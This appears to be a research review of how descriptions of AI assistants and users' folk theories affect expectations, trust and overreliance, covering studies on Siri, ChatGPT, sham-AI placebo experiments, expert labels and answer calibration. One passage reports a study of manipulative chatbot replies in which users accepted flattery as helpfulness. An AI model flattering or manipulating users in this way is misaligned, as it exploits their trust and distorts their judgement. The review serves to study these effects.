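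This looks like contrast, in which high expectations make ordinary failures seem worse. It is harder to say whether the retreat to simple tasks was also underreliance. Siri was unreliable at many complex tasks in 2014, so avoiding them may have been good calibration. Continuing to avoid them once Siri had improved would have been underreliance.

Google Now offers a rough comparison because it had less of a personality. Its users treated it as voice search, never called it "he" or "she", and had more accurate expectations. But there were only five of them, the two products had different abilities, and people who wanted a plain tool may have chosen Google Now.

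Easter eggs are also part of an assistant's persona, so the interviews do not isolate the effect of what Apple said at launch. Because Luger and Sellen recruited only regular users, they would have missed anyone who enjoyed the jokes for a week and then stopped using the assistant. Play may therefore lead to lasting use less often than the interviews suggest.

### Strange answers from chatbots

In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 and experience "nonsensical hallucinations", meaningless replies to ordinary requests. Participants who had studied computer science or had often used similar systems treated the nonsense as an error. Novices thought that ChatGPT was acting of its own accord.

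ChatGPT's nonsensical reply abruptly changed how participants saw it. It had seemed soothing and polite, but now seemed like either an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity. The surprise made people replace their theory with one that was no more accurate. Experienced users could attribute the reply to a software error, but novices who had thought of ChatGPT as a polite character could explain it only in terms of that character.

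If so, a launch that presents an assistant as a friend may leave novices badly prepared for its first strange answer. This is conjecture, because the researchers did not vary how they introduced ChatGPT. Newer models also produce outright nonsense much less often than ChatGPT 3.5 did, and a fluent wrong answer may not surprise novices.

A surprise can also drive people away. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates, covering just over a year, in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*. Students who had to reword prompts, got frustrated or asked for clarification were more likely to drift away. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week, ahead of success at any type of task. Declining a task without trying it damaged later use at least as much as making an error.

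The researchers think that students find it rewarding when ChatGPT admits and corrects a mistake. Alternatively, ChatGPT may mostly apologise to students who complain, and those students may already be more committed. In either case, returning to ChatGPT doesn't mean relying on it wisely, because a student may return after a gracious apology and then accept a second wrong answer.

Trust can also depend on how simple a person's mental model is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people to go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with two chatbots. Gemini used Google's own hotel search, and ChatGPT used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew where they thought their personal information went.

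Wang and colleagues identified four mental models, which differed in the role people gave the chatbot. In one, the chatbot represented its parent company. Participants had varied and complicated pictures of Gemini but a simple and consistent picture of ChatGPT with its add-on, and they trusted ChatGPT more. This was unexpected, because people usually trust a company's own services more than those of outside partners. The researchers concluded that the simpler mental model led to higher trust.

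That may be right, since someone who pictures fewer steps sees fewer places where data could leak. But the two chatbots also came from different companies, and people may worry more about what Google does with their data. This trust was mostly about privacy, so the result does not show that a simple launch message would make people accept more wrong answers.

### Dismissive theories mislead too

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the programs behind chatbots, argues that dismissive slogans such as "just autocomplete" cause errors of their own. Encouraging people to think of chatbots in less human terms may therefore not be enough to prevent misunderstanding. Lin describes each misconception as a partial truth mistaken for a complete explanation.

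| Folk theory | What is true | The mistake that follows |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete, or a parrot | Basic training consists of predicting the next piece of text | Dismissing what the finished product can do, especially with tools |
| It is the average of the internet | Training captures patterns across a huge body of text | Assuming that output has to be bland |
| It only memorises its training data | Models sometimes repeat text word for word | Treating every answer as copied |
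| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use, but a product may store information separately | Expecting it to learn from every chat, or assuming that it keeps nothing |
| Its safety training is a removable filter | Safety training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills | Assuming that the training has no side effects and is easy to undo |
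| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models can do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Crediting it with beliefs and rights, or dismissing its real abilities |

A user who believes that a chatbot is just autocomplete might show underreliance by rejecting a correct sum, not realising that the chatbot had used a calculator. The same user might also tell it private things, assuming that autocomplete keeps no records, when the product in fact stores them.

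Several of these slogans began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots", for example, was shorthand for a broad critique of very large models that covered where their data came from and the harm that human-like text can do. Lin argues that such phrases become folk theories when people detach them from the original argument and use them as complete descriptions. The same could happen to a launch slogan. Altman compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert, and a listener may remember the comparison but forget any limits stated with it.

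Experts can hold the same misconceptions. Lin finds traces of them in the AI policies of academic publishers, one of which states that the models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. But Lin's paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how many people hold each theory or how the theories affect their reliance on AI.

### What carries over from feeds to chatbots

People form theories about both feeds and chatbots from a mixture of use, hearsay and analogy. Use alone probably does little to correct these theories. Facebook users went years without noticing that their feed was filtered because nothing made it obvious, and someone who never looks up a chatbot's references could go just as long without learning that it invents some of them.

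Many Facebook users, though, did not know that an algorithm was choosing their posts, whereas people who open a chatbot generally know that they are using AI. Chatbot users' mistakes are more likely to concern what the AI can do. Facebook users could also blame their friends for missing posts, but in a chatbot conversation the most human-seeming party is the chatbot itself. AI can seem human even without conversing. Di Lodovico and colleagues (2025), in *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, interviewed 20 people about Stable Diffusion, which turns written prompts into pictures, and found that they attributed various "mental states" to it.

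The biggest difference between feeds and chatbots is that a chatbot will answer questions about itself. Facebook users in 2015 could not ask the feed why a friend's posts had disappeared, but a chatbot user can ask what it remembers or how sure it is, and will get a fluent reply that may be wrong. A chatbot can therefore reinforce or contradict its launch description in every conversation, so the findings on feeds are a poor guide to how long a first description influences users.

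Conversation may also make problems harder to notice. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily spotted an overconfident tone or a false claim to authority, but they often accepted flattery and politeness as normal helpfulness. People might therefore see through an oracle framing more easily than a friendly one, although people judging replies in a study are probably more alert than they would be at home.

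Most of these studies involved between 14 and 40 people, which is enough to discover that a theory exists but not to estimate how common it is. More importantly for launch framing, none of the researchers controlled what people had heard before they first used a system. A woman who calls Siri "he" may have got the idea from an advertisement, a friend or the voice itself, and researchers cannot tell which from an interview.

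## Does the same assistant seem better or worse depending on how it is described?

Experimenters can vary the description of a new system and compare people's ratings, while interviewers can't control what people heard about Siri years ago. Psychologists have two theories that predict opposite results.

### Two theories and an equation

According to assimilation theory, people tend to see what they expect, so an impressive description should make an assistant seem better. According to contrast theory, the same description should make it seem worse, because people judge an assistant by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, trace both theories to work published in 1958 by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and colleagues.

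Suppose an assistant's work deserves 6 out of 10. Fay has read that the assistant is an expert and expects a 9, while Gus has read that it is a beginner and expects a 4. Under assimilation, each rating moves towards what the person expected, so Fay might give 6.9 and Gus 5.4. Under contrast, each rating moves away from what the person expected, so Fay might give 5.1 and Gus 6.6.

The expectation-disconfirmation model, from marketing research, can accommodate both results. *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), by Richard Oliver, proposed that satisfaction depends on what people expected and also on disconfirmation, the gap between what they expected and what they got. Oliver found support for the model in a field study of people who did or did not get a flu inoculation. In a simplified version, if E is the expectation and P is the performance,

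rating = E + k × (P − E)

where k is the weight people give to the gap. Fay's rating is 9 + k × (−3), and Gus's is 4 + k × 2.

| Weight on the gap (k) | Fay, who expected 9 | Gus, who expected 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.9 | 5.4 | Assimilation |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | The description makes no difference |
| 1.3 | 5.1 | 6.6 | Contrast |

The weight k may differ between people and products. Newcastle University's *Expectation Confirmation Theory* explains that people may rely on their expectations when a technology is complex and its performance is hard to judge, which would make k smaller. Bad experiences also tend to affect satisfaction more than good ones. If k were 1.6 for disappointments and 1.3 for pleasant surprises, Fay's rating would fall to 4.2 and Gus's would stay at 6.6.

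In *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, Bhattacherjee (2001) adapted the model to explain why people keep using software, and tested it in a survey of online banking customers. Their intention to continue depended on how satisfied they were and how useful they found the service, so a disappointed customer may stay because the product is useful. Suppose Fay and Gus rate their satisfaction with an assistant at 5.1 and 6.6, but both rate its usefulness at 8. If the two ratings count equally, Fay's intention to continue is 6.55 and Gus's is 7.3, which is half the gap in their satisfaction.

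### The travel agent behind the chatbot

To test the two theories, Khadpe and colleagues hired five customer-support workers to pose as a travel-booking chatbot. They used people because they wanted it to perform better than the chatbots of the time. The workers replied in a neutral tone, looked up flights and hotels in a prepared database, and said so when the database had no answer. They did not know how the researchers had described the chatbot to each participant.

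In the first experiment, 140 people planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris. Four groups first read that the chatbot was modelled on a certain kind of person, and a fifth group read no such metaphor. The researchers chose the four metaphors by asking other people to rate them for warmth and competence. A "trained professional travel assistant" seemed competent and warm, a "shrewd travel executive" competent but cold, a "toddler" warm but incompetent, and an "inexperienced teenager" neither.

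Every rating below is on a scale from 1 to 5. The last row comes from a separate experiment with 80 other people, who read a description but never used the chatbot.

| Measure | High-competence metaphors | Low-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 3.10 | 2.41 |
| Usability, after use | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Intention to keep using it | 3.42 | 4.25 |
| Desire to cooperate with it | 3.69 | 4.39 |
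| Interest in trying it, from the description alone | 2.95 | 1.50 |

The low-competence metaphors made people expect less and then like the chatbot more, as contrast theory predicts. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people forgive fewer mistakes in a system they expect to be competent. But the high-competence group's usability ratings also rose after use, so on average that group was not disappointed. A smaller pleasant surprise would explain its lower ratings just as well. The simplified equation fits the four usability ratings if k is about 1.6, but four numbers are too few to test the equation, so the fit only illustrates contrast.

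People who read no metaphor expected a usability of 2.99, close to the 3.10 expected by those who read that the chatbot was like a professional or an executive. People already expected a fairly competent chatbot, and most of the difference came from the metaphors that lowered their expectations. An oracle framing may therefore raise expectations less than its writers hope, at least among people who already think highly of AI.

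Warmth had the opposite effect. People who read a warm metaphor wanted to cooperate more (4.23 against 3.85), wrote more in total (101 words against 82) and spent about four minutes longer with the chatbot. This looks more like assimilation, but only partly, because they did not rate the chatbot as significantly warmer afterwards and were no more likely to want to keep using it.

A second experiment, with 120 people, compared five warm metaphors, from a toddler to a trained professional. Intention to keep using the chatbot was 4.42 in the toddler group and between 3.35 and 3.55 for a young student, a recent graduate and a professional. Khadpe and colleagues describe this intention as declining steadily as expected competence rises, but only the toddler group differed reliably from any other. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences.

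Much of the evidence for contrast therefore comes from very unflattering descriptions, which few companies would use to launch an assistant. The toddler metaphor may also have raised cooperation scores partly because the scores included how likely people would be to help the AI, and people are generally inclined to help toddlers.

### Good ratings or more customers

A description that earns good ratings after use may stop people from trying the product. Among the 80 people who only read descriptions, interest in trying the chatbot averaged 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional and 1.63 when it was described as a toddler. They also expected to be more cooperative with a competent system and more tolerant of its errors, but people in the other experiments reported the opposite after using one.

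Suppose 1,000 people read a launch post. If the post describes the assistant as an expert, 300 of them try it and half of those stay. If it describes the assistant modestly, 150 try it and 80 percent of those stay. The company does better by overselling because it keeps 150 users instead of 120, even though it loses 150 instead of 30.

Whoever writes a launch announcement therefore has a conflict of interest. The company gains the extra sign-ups immediately, while users bear much of the burden of finding out what the assistant can't do. A marketing team with a target for new users has even less reason to be modest, because the people who leave won't count against it. Khadpe and colleagues had people rate the descriptions of five real chatbots, including Tay and Xiaoice, and found that the descriptions generally signalled high competence.

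They advise designers to attract people with a competent metaphor and then lower expectations once the conversation starts, for example by having the chatbot say that it is still learning. Designers could also introduce it as a trainee that will grow into a professional. Either approach might keep more users, but that is a different goal from giving them accurate expectations. The workers behind the chatbot performed as well as people do, so the toddler metaphor was the least accurate, even though it earned the best ratings.

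### Telling people that a chatbot cares

A description can also concern an assistant's motives. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to try a chatbot that offered mental health support and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says*, one group read that the chatbot was trained to have empathy, another that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service, and a third that it was an ordinary text-completion program without motives.

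In each group, about half the people talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA. The GPT-3 chatbot received the following ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| It is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
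| It gives effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| I would recommend it to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 |

These results fit assimilation. Describing the chatbot as caring raised even the ratings of its advice, although a kind motive does not make advice more accurate. Compared with the description that denied any motive, the warning about manipulation lowered trust but hardly changed the other ratings, including willingness to recommend the chatbot to a friend.

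MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* also reports that 88 percent of people who read the caring description believed it, compared with 44 percent of those who read the warning. Many people evidently took the chatbot's friendliness as sincere, even though a manipulative chatbot would be friendly too.

With ELIZA, the description made no detectable difference to any rating of the chatbot. Trust averaged between 1.83 and 2.02 in all three groups. People found ELIZA very repetitive and often nonsensical. Even the people who still thought it had caring motives rated its empathy only 3.40 out of 7 on average. ELIZA's ratings had plenty of room to rise with the caring description, so a description probably works only if the product is good enough to make it believable.

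The researchers also argue that a description can partly make itself true. A language model tends to continue in the tone of the conversation, so a user who expects kindness may write more warmly and get warmer replies, which confirm the expectation. Khadpe's hired workers were less able to reinforce expectations this way because they had instructions to stay neutral.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues looked for the loop by using software to score how positive each message was. Among people who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, both the users' and the chatbot's messages became more negative as the conversation went on. Among those who thought it cared, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive according to one of two scoring programs, but the users' messages did not. The evidence for a negative loop is therefore stronger than the evidence for a positive one.

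Even the downward spiral has another explanation. The researchers grouped these conversations by the motive people reported afterwards, not by the description they had been randomly assigned. Some people might have decided that the chatbot was manipulative only after the conversation turned negative. Comparing tone between the randomly assigned groups would give a clearer answer.

### Help from an AI that does not exist

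Some experimenters go further and describe an AI that isn't there, much as a drug trial uses a sugar pill. If people still report a benefit, it must come from the description or from their general beliefs about AI. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) used this method with word puzzles in which people unscrambled letters.

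In the first experiment, some people were told that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. Others were told that an AI would watch them through a webcam, estimate their stress from their heart rate and expression, and adjust the difficulty to match. A third group was told that nothing would adapt. In fact, all 255 people included in the analysis got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

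People who were told about the adjustment for mistakes expected to do better than those who expected no help, and afterwards they still thought they had done better. The webcam story had no such effect, although it sounded more sophisticated. Neither story significantly changed how many puzzles people solved. They solved about 71 percent when they expected no help, 71 percent when told about the adjustment for mistakes, and 68 percent when told about the webcam AI.

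The webcam story raised expectations in a second experiment, where 75 people did one set of 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and another without it. They expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without. Afterward, they still rated their performance with the AI more highly, even though they solved about 61 percent of the puzzles either way. People in the first experiment had read about a rival system, while in the second the only alternative was no help. How impressive a description seems may depend on what people can compare it with.

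Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more from the AI tended to do better with it. This could mean that confidence helps some people concentrate, but the researchers did not assign confidence levels, so the correlation does not establish that expectations improved scores.

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) compared a negative description of an AI with a positive one. In the experiment, 64 people identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. About half read that an AI would improve their performance and reduce stress. The others read that it was unreliable, had made earlier users perform worse and had caused them stress. Everyone wore electrodes through which the AI supposedly monitored them, and did the task once with the AI "active" and once with it "inactive", but there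 was no AI in either case.

Both groups expected to do better with the AI on. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged 142 of 200 letters right with it and 130 without. They also did very slightly better when they believed it was on, answering in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1 percent right instead of 89.4. The gain would hardly matter in practice, but it appeared whichever description people had read.

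Kloft and colleagues conclude that people are biased in favour of AI even when it is described negatively. The bias seems real, but the experiment was too small to show that the descriptions had no effect. People who had read the positive description gave the AI higher average ratings on every question in the final evaluation, including how easy it made the task and how much potential it had. Only one of these differences was reliable on its own, but together they suggest a modest effect that a larger experiment might have detected. In addition, only 27 of the 64 people said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI.

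The researchers then gave the negative description to 90 people online. Forty-six had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, while the rest could skim it.

| Expectation after the negative description | Could skim it | Had to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance with the AI (4 is neutral) | 5.11 | 4.59 |
| Speed with the AI (50 is neutral) | 70 | 61 |
| Extra correct answers with the AI, out of 200 | About 20 | About 3 |

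Making sure people understood the warning lowered their expectations. But even those who had just confirmed that the AI made people perform worse still expected it to help them overall and make them faster. Some said that AI generally improves performance, so this one would too. A launch warning therefore has to overcome what people already believe about AI, and many people will not read it closely enough for it to work.

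An AI label can raise expectations without changing what people think afterwards. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to do better with a computer mouse that supposedly had AI support. After using it, they rated its usability and the effort it took no differently, and they performed no better. The paper suggests this may be because people have used mice for years and know how one should feel.

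### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement probably arises because some descriptions were easier to check than others. Someone booking a trip can see whether the chatbot has found a suitable hotel, and someone moving a mouse can feel whether it works. It is much harder to judge whether a chatbot cares, or whether an invisible system has made a puzzle easier. When people can't check, they rely on what they have read, which favours assimilation. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an experiment with landing pages for a chatbot, likewise found that ratings reflected expectations more than performance.

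This may also explain the difference between warmth and competence. Users test an assistant's competence whenever they ask it for something, but a polite assistant rarely does anything to disprove a claim that it cares. If so, users should keep believing that an assistant is friendly for longer than they believe it is an expert, at least on tasks where mistakes are easy to see. Belief in its expertise might last just as long on tasks where mistakes are hard to see, such as legal or medical questions.

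The effect of a description also depends on the assistant's actual quality. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Michalco and colleagues in which people saw good, neutral or bad ratings of a video game before playing it. Good ratings led people to rate the game more highly if it lived up to them, but lower if they didn't enjoy it. Praise can therefore improve users' opinion of a good assistant and worsen their opinion of a bad one. If an assistant is excellent at some tasks and poor at others, the same slogan could have both effects on one user.

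The choice of measure can also change the answer. In Khadpe's experiment, metaphors that implied warmth increased people's desire to cooperate with the chatbot but not their intention to keep using it. Metaphors that implied competence attracted people before they used the chatbot but lowered their ratings afterwards. In Kosch's second experiment, the description led people to rate their performance higher, although they didn't perform better. A company could truthfully report that its new description worked or failed, depending on what it measured and when.

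### A rating is not reliance

These experiments show little about overreliance, because none recorded how people acted on right and wrong answers. Khadpe and colleagues asked people whether they would cooperate with the chatbot or use it again, but did not measure how trustworthy they found it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured trust, but not whether anyone followed the chatbot's advice.

It isn't clear whether describing an assistant as an expert or as a beginner would be riskier. Someone who expects an expert might accept a wrong answer on the first day. But someone who expects a beginner and is pleasantly surprised might come to trust the assistant more than its accuracy warrants, and stop checking its answers after a week. Better ratings for a modest description could therefore be an early sign of overreliance.

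An experiment by Villa and colleagues, which Kloft and colleagues summarise, comes closest of these placebo studies to measuring risky behaviour. People who expected a lot of support from a sham AI tended to take greater risks than people without AI assistance. Participants had no AI advice to accept or reject, so even this experiment measured willingness to gamble rather than reliance on an assistant's answers.

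## Does presenting an assistant as an expert make people accept its errors?

According to the oracle hypothesis, an oracle framing causes overreliance in three steps. Calling an assistant an expert makes people think it is more competent, so they check its answers less and accept more of the wrong ones. The effects of these steps multiply, so if each is weak, the overall effect is even weaker. Suppose an expert label improves the opinion of 20 users in every 100, half of those 20 stop checking as a result, and checking would have caught half of the errors they met. Users would then accept an extra 5 percent of all the wrong answers (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5).

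### Does an expert title make an assistant seem more competent?

In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient asked for health advice (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026). One group read that the advice came from a licensed human nurse, another that it came from an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, and the rest that it came from ChatGPT, a general-purpose tool not built for clinical use. The researchers removed anyone who could not name the source, so inattention is unlikely to explain the results. The last two rows cover questions about cholesterol and chest pain.

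| Rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| The patient should take the advice (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |

The medical title gave the AI nurse no advantage over ChatGPT. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may benefit from being familiar, or that people already consider general assistants competent in most fields, including health. If the second explanation is right, an oracle framing mostly repeats what users already believe, as Khadpe's travel-chatbot experiment also suggested. But each participant in the nurse experiment saw only one source, and the title might have mattered more to people who could compare the nurse with ChatGPT.

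Presenting an assistant as an expert may also matter more to some people than to others. Participants who doubted doctors and preferred to manage their own health tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18). They did not rate ChatGPT any higher than other participants did.

The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. Some participants read advice that matched common sense, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Those who read the surprising advice rated it less credible (3.12 against 3.46), especially when it concerned chest pain. If people judge advice by whether it sounds right, they could accept a plausible error whatever the assistant's title. This experiment can't confirm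 that, because all of its risk-related advice was accurate.

Other descriptions have had similarly small effects. In *Always Check Important Information!*, telling people about AI's strengths instead of its limitations did not change how credible they found scientific text. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, in which policy messages were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as coming from AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. However, people can judge a policy argument on its merits more easily than they can judge a diagnosis.

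### Claims about accuracy

Stating a model's accuracy seems to have more effect than calling it an expert. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right for 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of people in earlier data, with a reminder at every prediction.

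All of them saw the same 40 predictions. After the first 20, a screen showed each person their own score and the model's, which was always 80 percent.

Before seeing that screen, people who had read a claim of 90 or 95 percent followed the model more often than people who had read a lower figure or none. Average agreement with the model was between about 73 and 89 percent in every group. The claim explained 3.6 percent of the variation in agreement and 6.1 percent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction after disagreeing with it. Once people had seen the scores, these figures fell to 0.7 and 1.4 percent. Paying people 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

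Yin and colleagues did not count right and wrong predictions separately, so their results show greater reliance but not necessarily overreliance. Only 3.4 percent of participants did at least as well as the model on the first 20 dates, so nearly everyone would have scored higher by copying it every time. A claim of 95 percent accuracy overstated the model's performance on these dates and probably led people to accept more of its errors, but it may also have improved their decisions overall.

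Whether a claim about accuracy still affects reliance after people see the model perform depends partly on how far apart the claims are. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 55 or 100 percent of the first 20 dates right. After a perfect score, reliance still differed between people who had read a claim of 60 percent and those who had read 90 percent. After a score of 55 percent, that difference was no longer detectable. But in a third experiment, with 1,042 people, which compared claims of 50 and 90 percent, the claim still affected reliance even after the poor score.

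Chatbot users rarely get this kind of feedback on accuracy. Experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that, without feedback, a consistently wrong assistant still persuaded people 48 percent of the time. On the other hand, few launches state an accuracy figure, and Yin's experiment in effect repeated the launch slogan above every answer, which no chatbot does.

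### Does higher trust let more errors through?

*Adjust for Trust* provides some of the most direct evidence on how trust affects whether people accept an AI's errors. In one of its studies, 20 doctors diagnosed 30 written cases with an AI's help. After each case, they saw the correct diagnosis and then rated their trust in the AI. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8 percent if it was lower. In these disagreements, doctors with low trust also rejected more of the AI's correct diagnoses (68 percent, compared with 40 percent otherwise).

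These doctors based their trust on the AI's record, not on how the AI was described, and the researchers did not assign trust levels at random. A doctor who finds the cases difficult may both trust the AI more and be less able to notice its mistakes. The study supports a link between trust and accepted errors, but it can't show that an expert label would make doctors accept more of them.

In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) studied whether people check health information from a chatbot. They had 57 people read its answers about coffee and heart health. The chatbot wrote either like a scientist, with technical terms and references to experts, or like a friend, with jokes and emojis. One of its three answers contained a factual error, and each answer linked to two accurate sources.

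The researchers predicted that people would click on fewer sources and accept more errors with the scientific persona. They concluded that persona design is a promising way to influence how often people click on sources. The effect on checking depended on health literacy, a person's ability to find, understand and use health information. With so few participants and only one error each, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on reliance. It also varied the persona rather than what people heard beforehand.

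People accept many errors even when nobody has called the assistant an expert. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned no reward, people with AI advice answered more questions, got fewer right, and were more confident than people without it. Rewarding accuracy made people consult the AI less and admit ignorance somewhat more often, but still far less often than when they had no AI.

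Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes similar experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave. More than half of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, and they tended to accept its answers without question even when it was wrong. An expert label can't make matters much worse for the many people who skip checking without any encouragement. It could do more harm to people who would otherwise have been careful.

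### A launch claim and a confident answer

An assistant's writing style can also make it seem expert. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely a model's answers were to be right. Participants saw only each question and the model's written answer, usually with an explanation. Some judged multiple-choice exam answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others judged trivia answers from a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers varied the wording of the answers but not the description of the models.

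They compared people's confidence with the model's own, which is the probability the model assigns to its answer being right. One measure, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into groups by confidence:

error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total. Suppose Hana is 90 percent confident in each of 50 answers, and 60 percent of them are right. She is 60 percent confident in each of another 50, and 50 percent of those are right. Her error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.2. By this measure, people did much worse than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

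The other measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

| Answers judged | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which of their answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it. Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the answers and had the models begin them with a phrase meaning sure, somewhat sure or not sure. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest versions gave only the answer and the phrase about certainty.

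People's confidence followed the wording, as it should, but it also rose with length. Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies, which is no real difference. In signal detection terms, length made people more willing to accept an answer (a more lenient criterion) without improving their sensitivity. A slogan could also have this effect, but length has it with every answer.

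On the multiple-choice questions, people picked the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. People may accept an answer because they don't know enough to improve on it. The researchers also calculated that if the wording always matched the model's own confidence, people would be better at judging which answers to doubt, but their own answers would be no more accurate.

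These models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time, so people probably overestimated them more than they would in everyday use. Still, the experiment shows that answers alone can create misplaced confidence, so a company could introduce its assistant modestly and still have users trust it too much if it writes long, assured replies to everything.

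Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, compared disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations with an authoritative writing style. According to Degachi and colleagues' summary, the chatbot's assertiveness affected people's trust, but the disclaimers did not. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), trust was also high whatever the disclaimer, averaging 3.94 out of 5 across 378 ratings of advice. A chatbot's writing style therefore seems to affect trust more than how the chatbot is described. But the descriptions Metzger and colleagues tested were warnings, so their study does not rule out that praise would raise trust.

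### When the expert gets something wrong

Algorithm aversion is researchers' term for people rejecting an algorithm that would serve them better than human judgement. Yin and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed human predictions. Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency, called algorithm appreciation. People in their research trusted predictions about song popularity and romantic matches, among other things, more when they thought the predictions came from an algorithm instead of a human expert. The preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement.

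The two findings are compatible if people start out favouring algorithms and turn against them after a visible error. Users' expertise also matters. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Logg's professional forecasters showed less algorithm appreciation than laypeople, which made them less accurate. The paper also cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, while novices were more susceptible to wrong advice. An oracle framing is therefore probably riskier for novices, while professionals may need persuading to use a good system at all.

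An expert claim could make errors more damaging to trust by raising expectations, but Yin's first experiment found no such backlash. Some people read that the model was 95 percent accurate and then learned that it had scored only 80 percent. They followed it more often afterwards, as did every other group, probably because people compared the model's score with their own, which was usually lower.

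The pattern did not hold when the shortfall was large. People who had read a claim of 90 percent and then saw a score of 55 percent did not follow the model more, even when they scored lower themselves. Their reported trust fell slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. A very exaggerated claim seems to have kept the model from gaining extra trust, without causing a clear backlash.

A claim of 95 percent accuracy still allows for some errors, though, while "an expert on everything" does not. Yin's participants also saw a summary score rather than a glaring error such as an invented court case. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from ChatGPT. Forty-nine percent said such answers had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a small drop and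 31 percent a significant loss.

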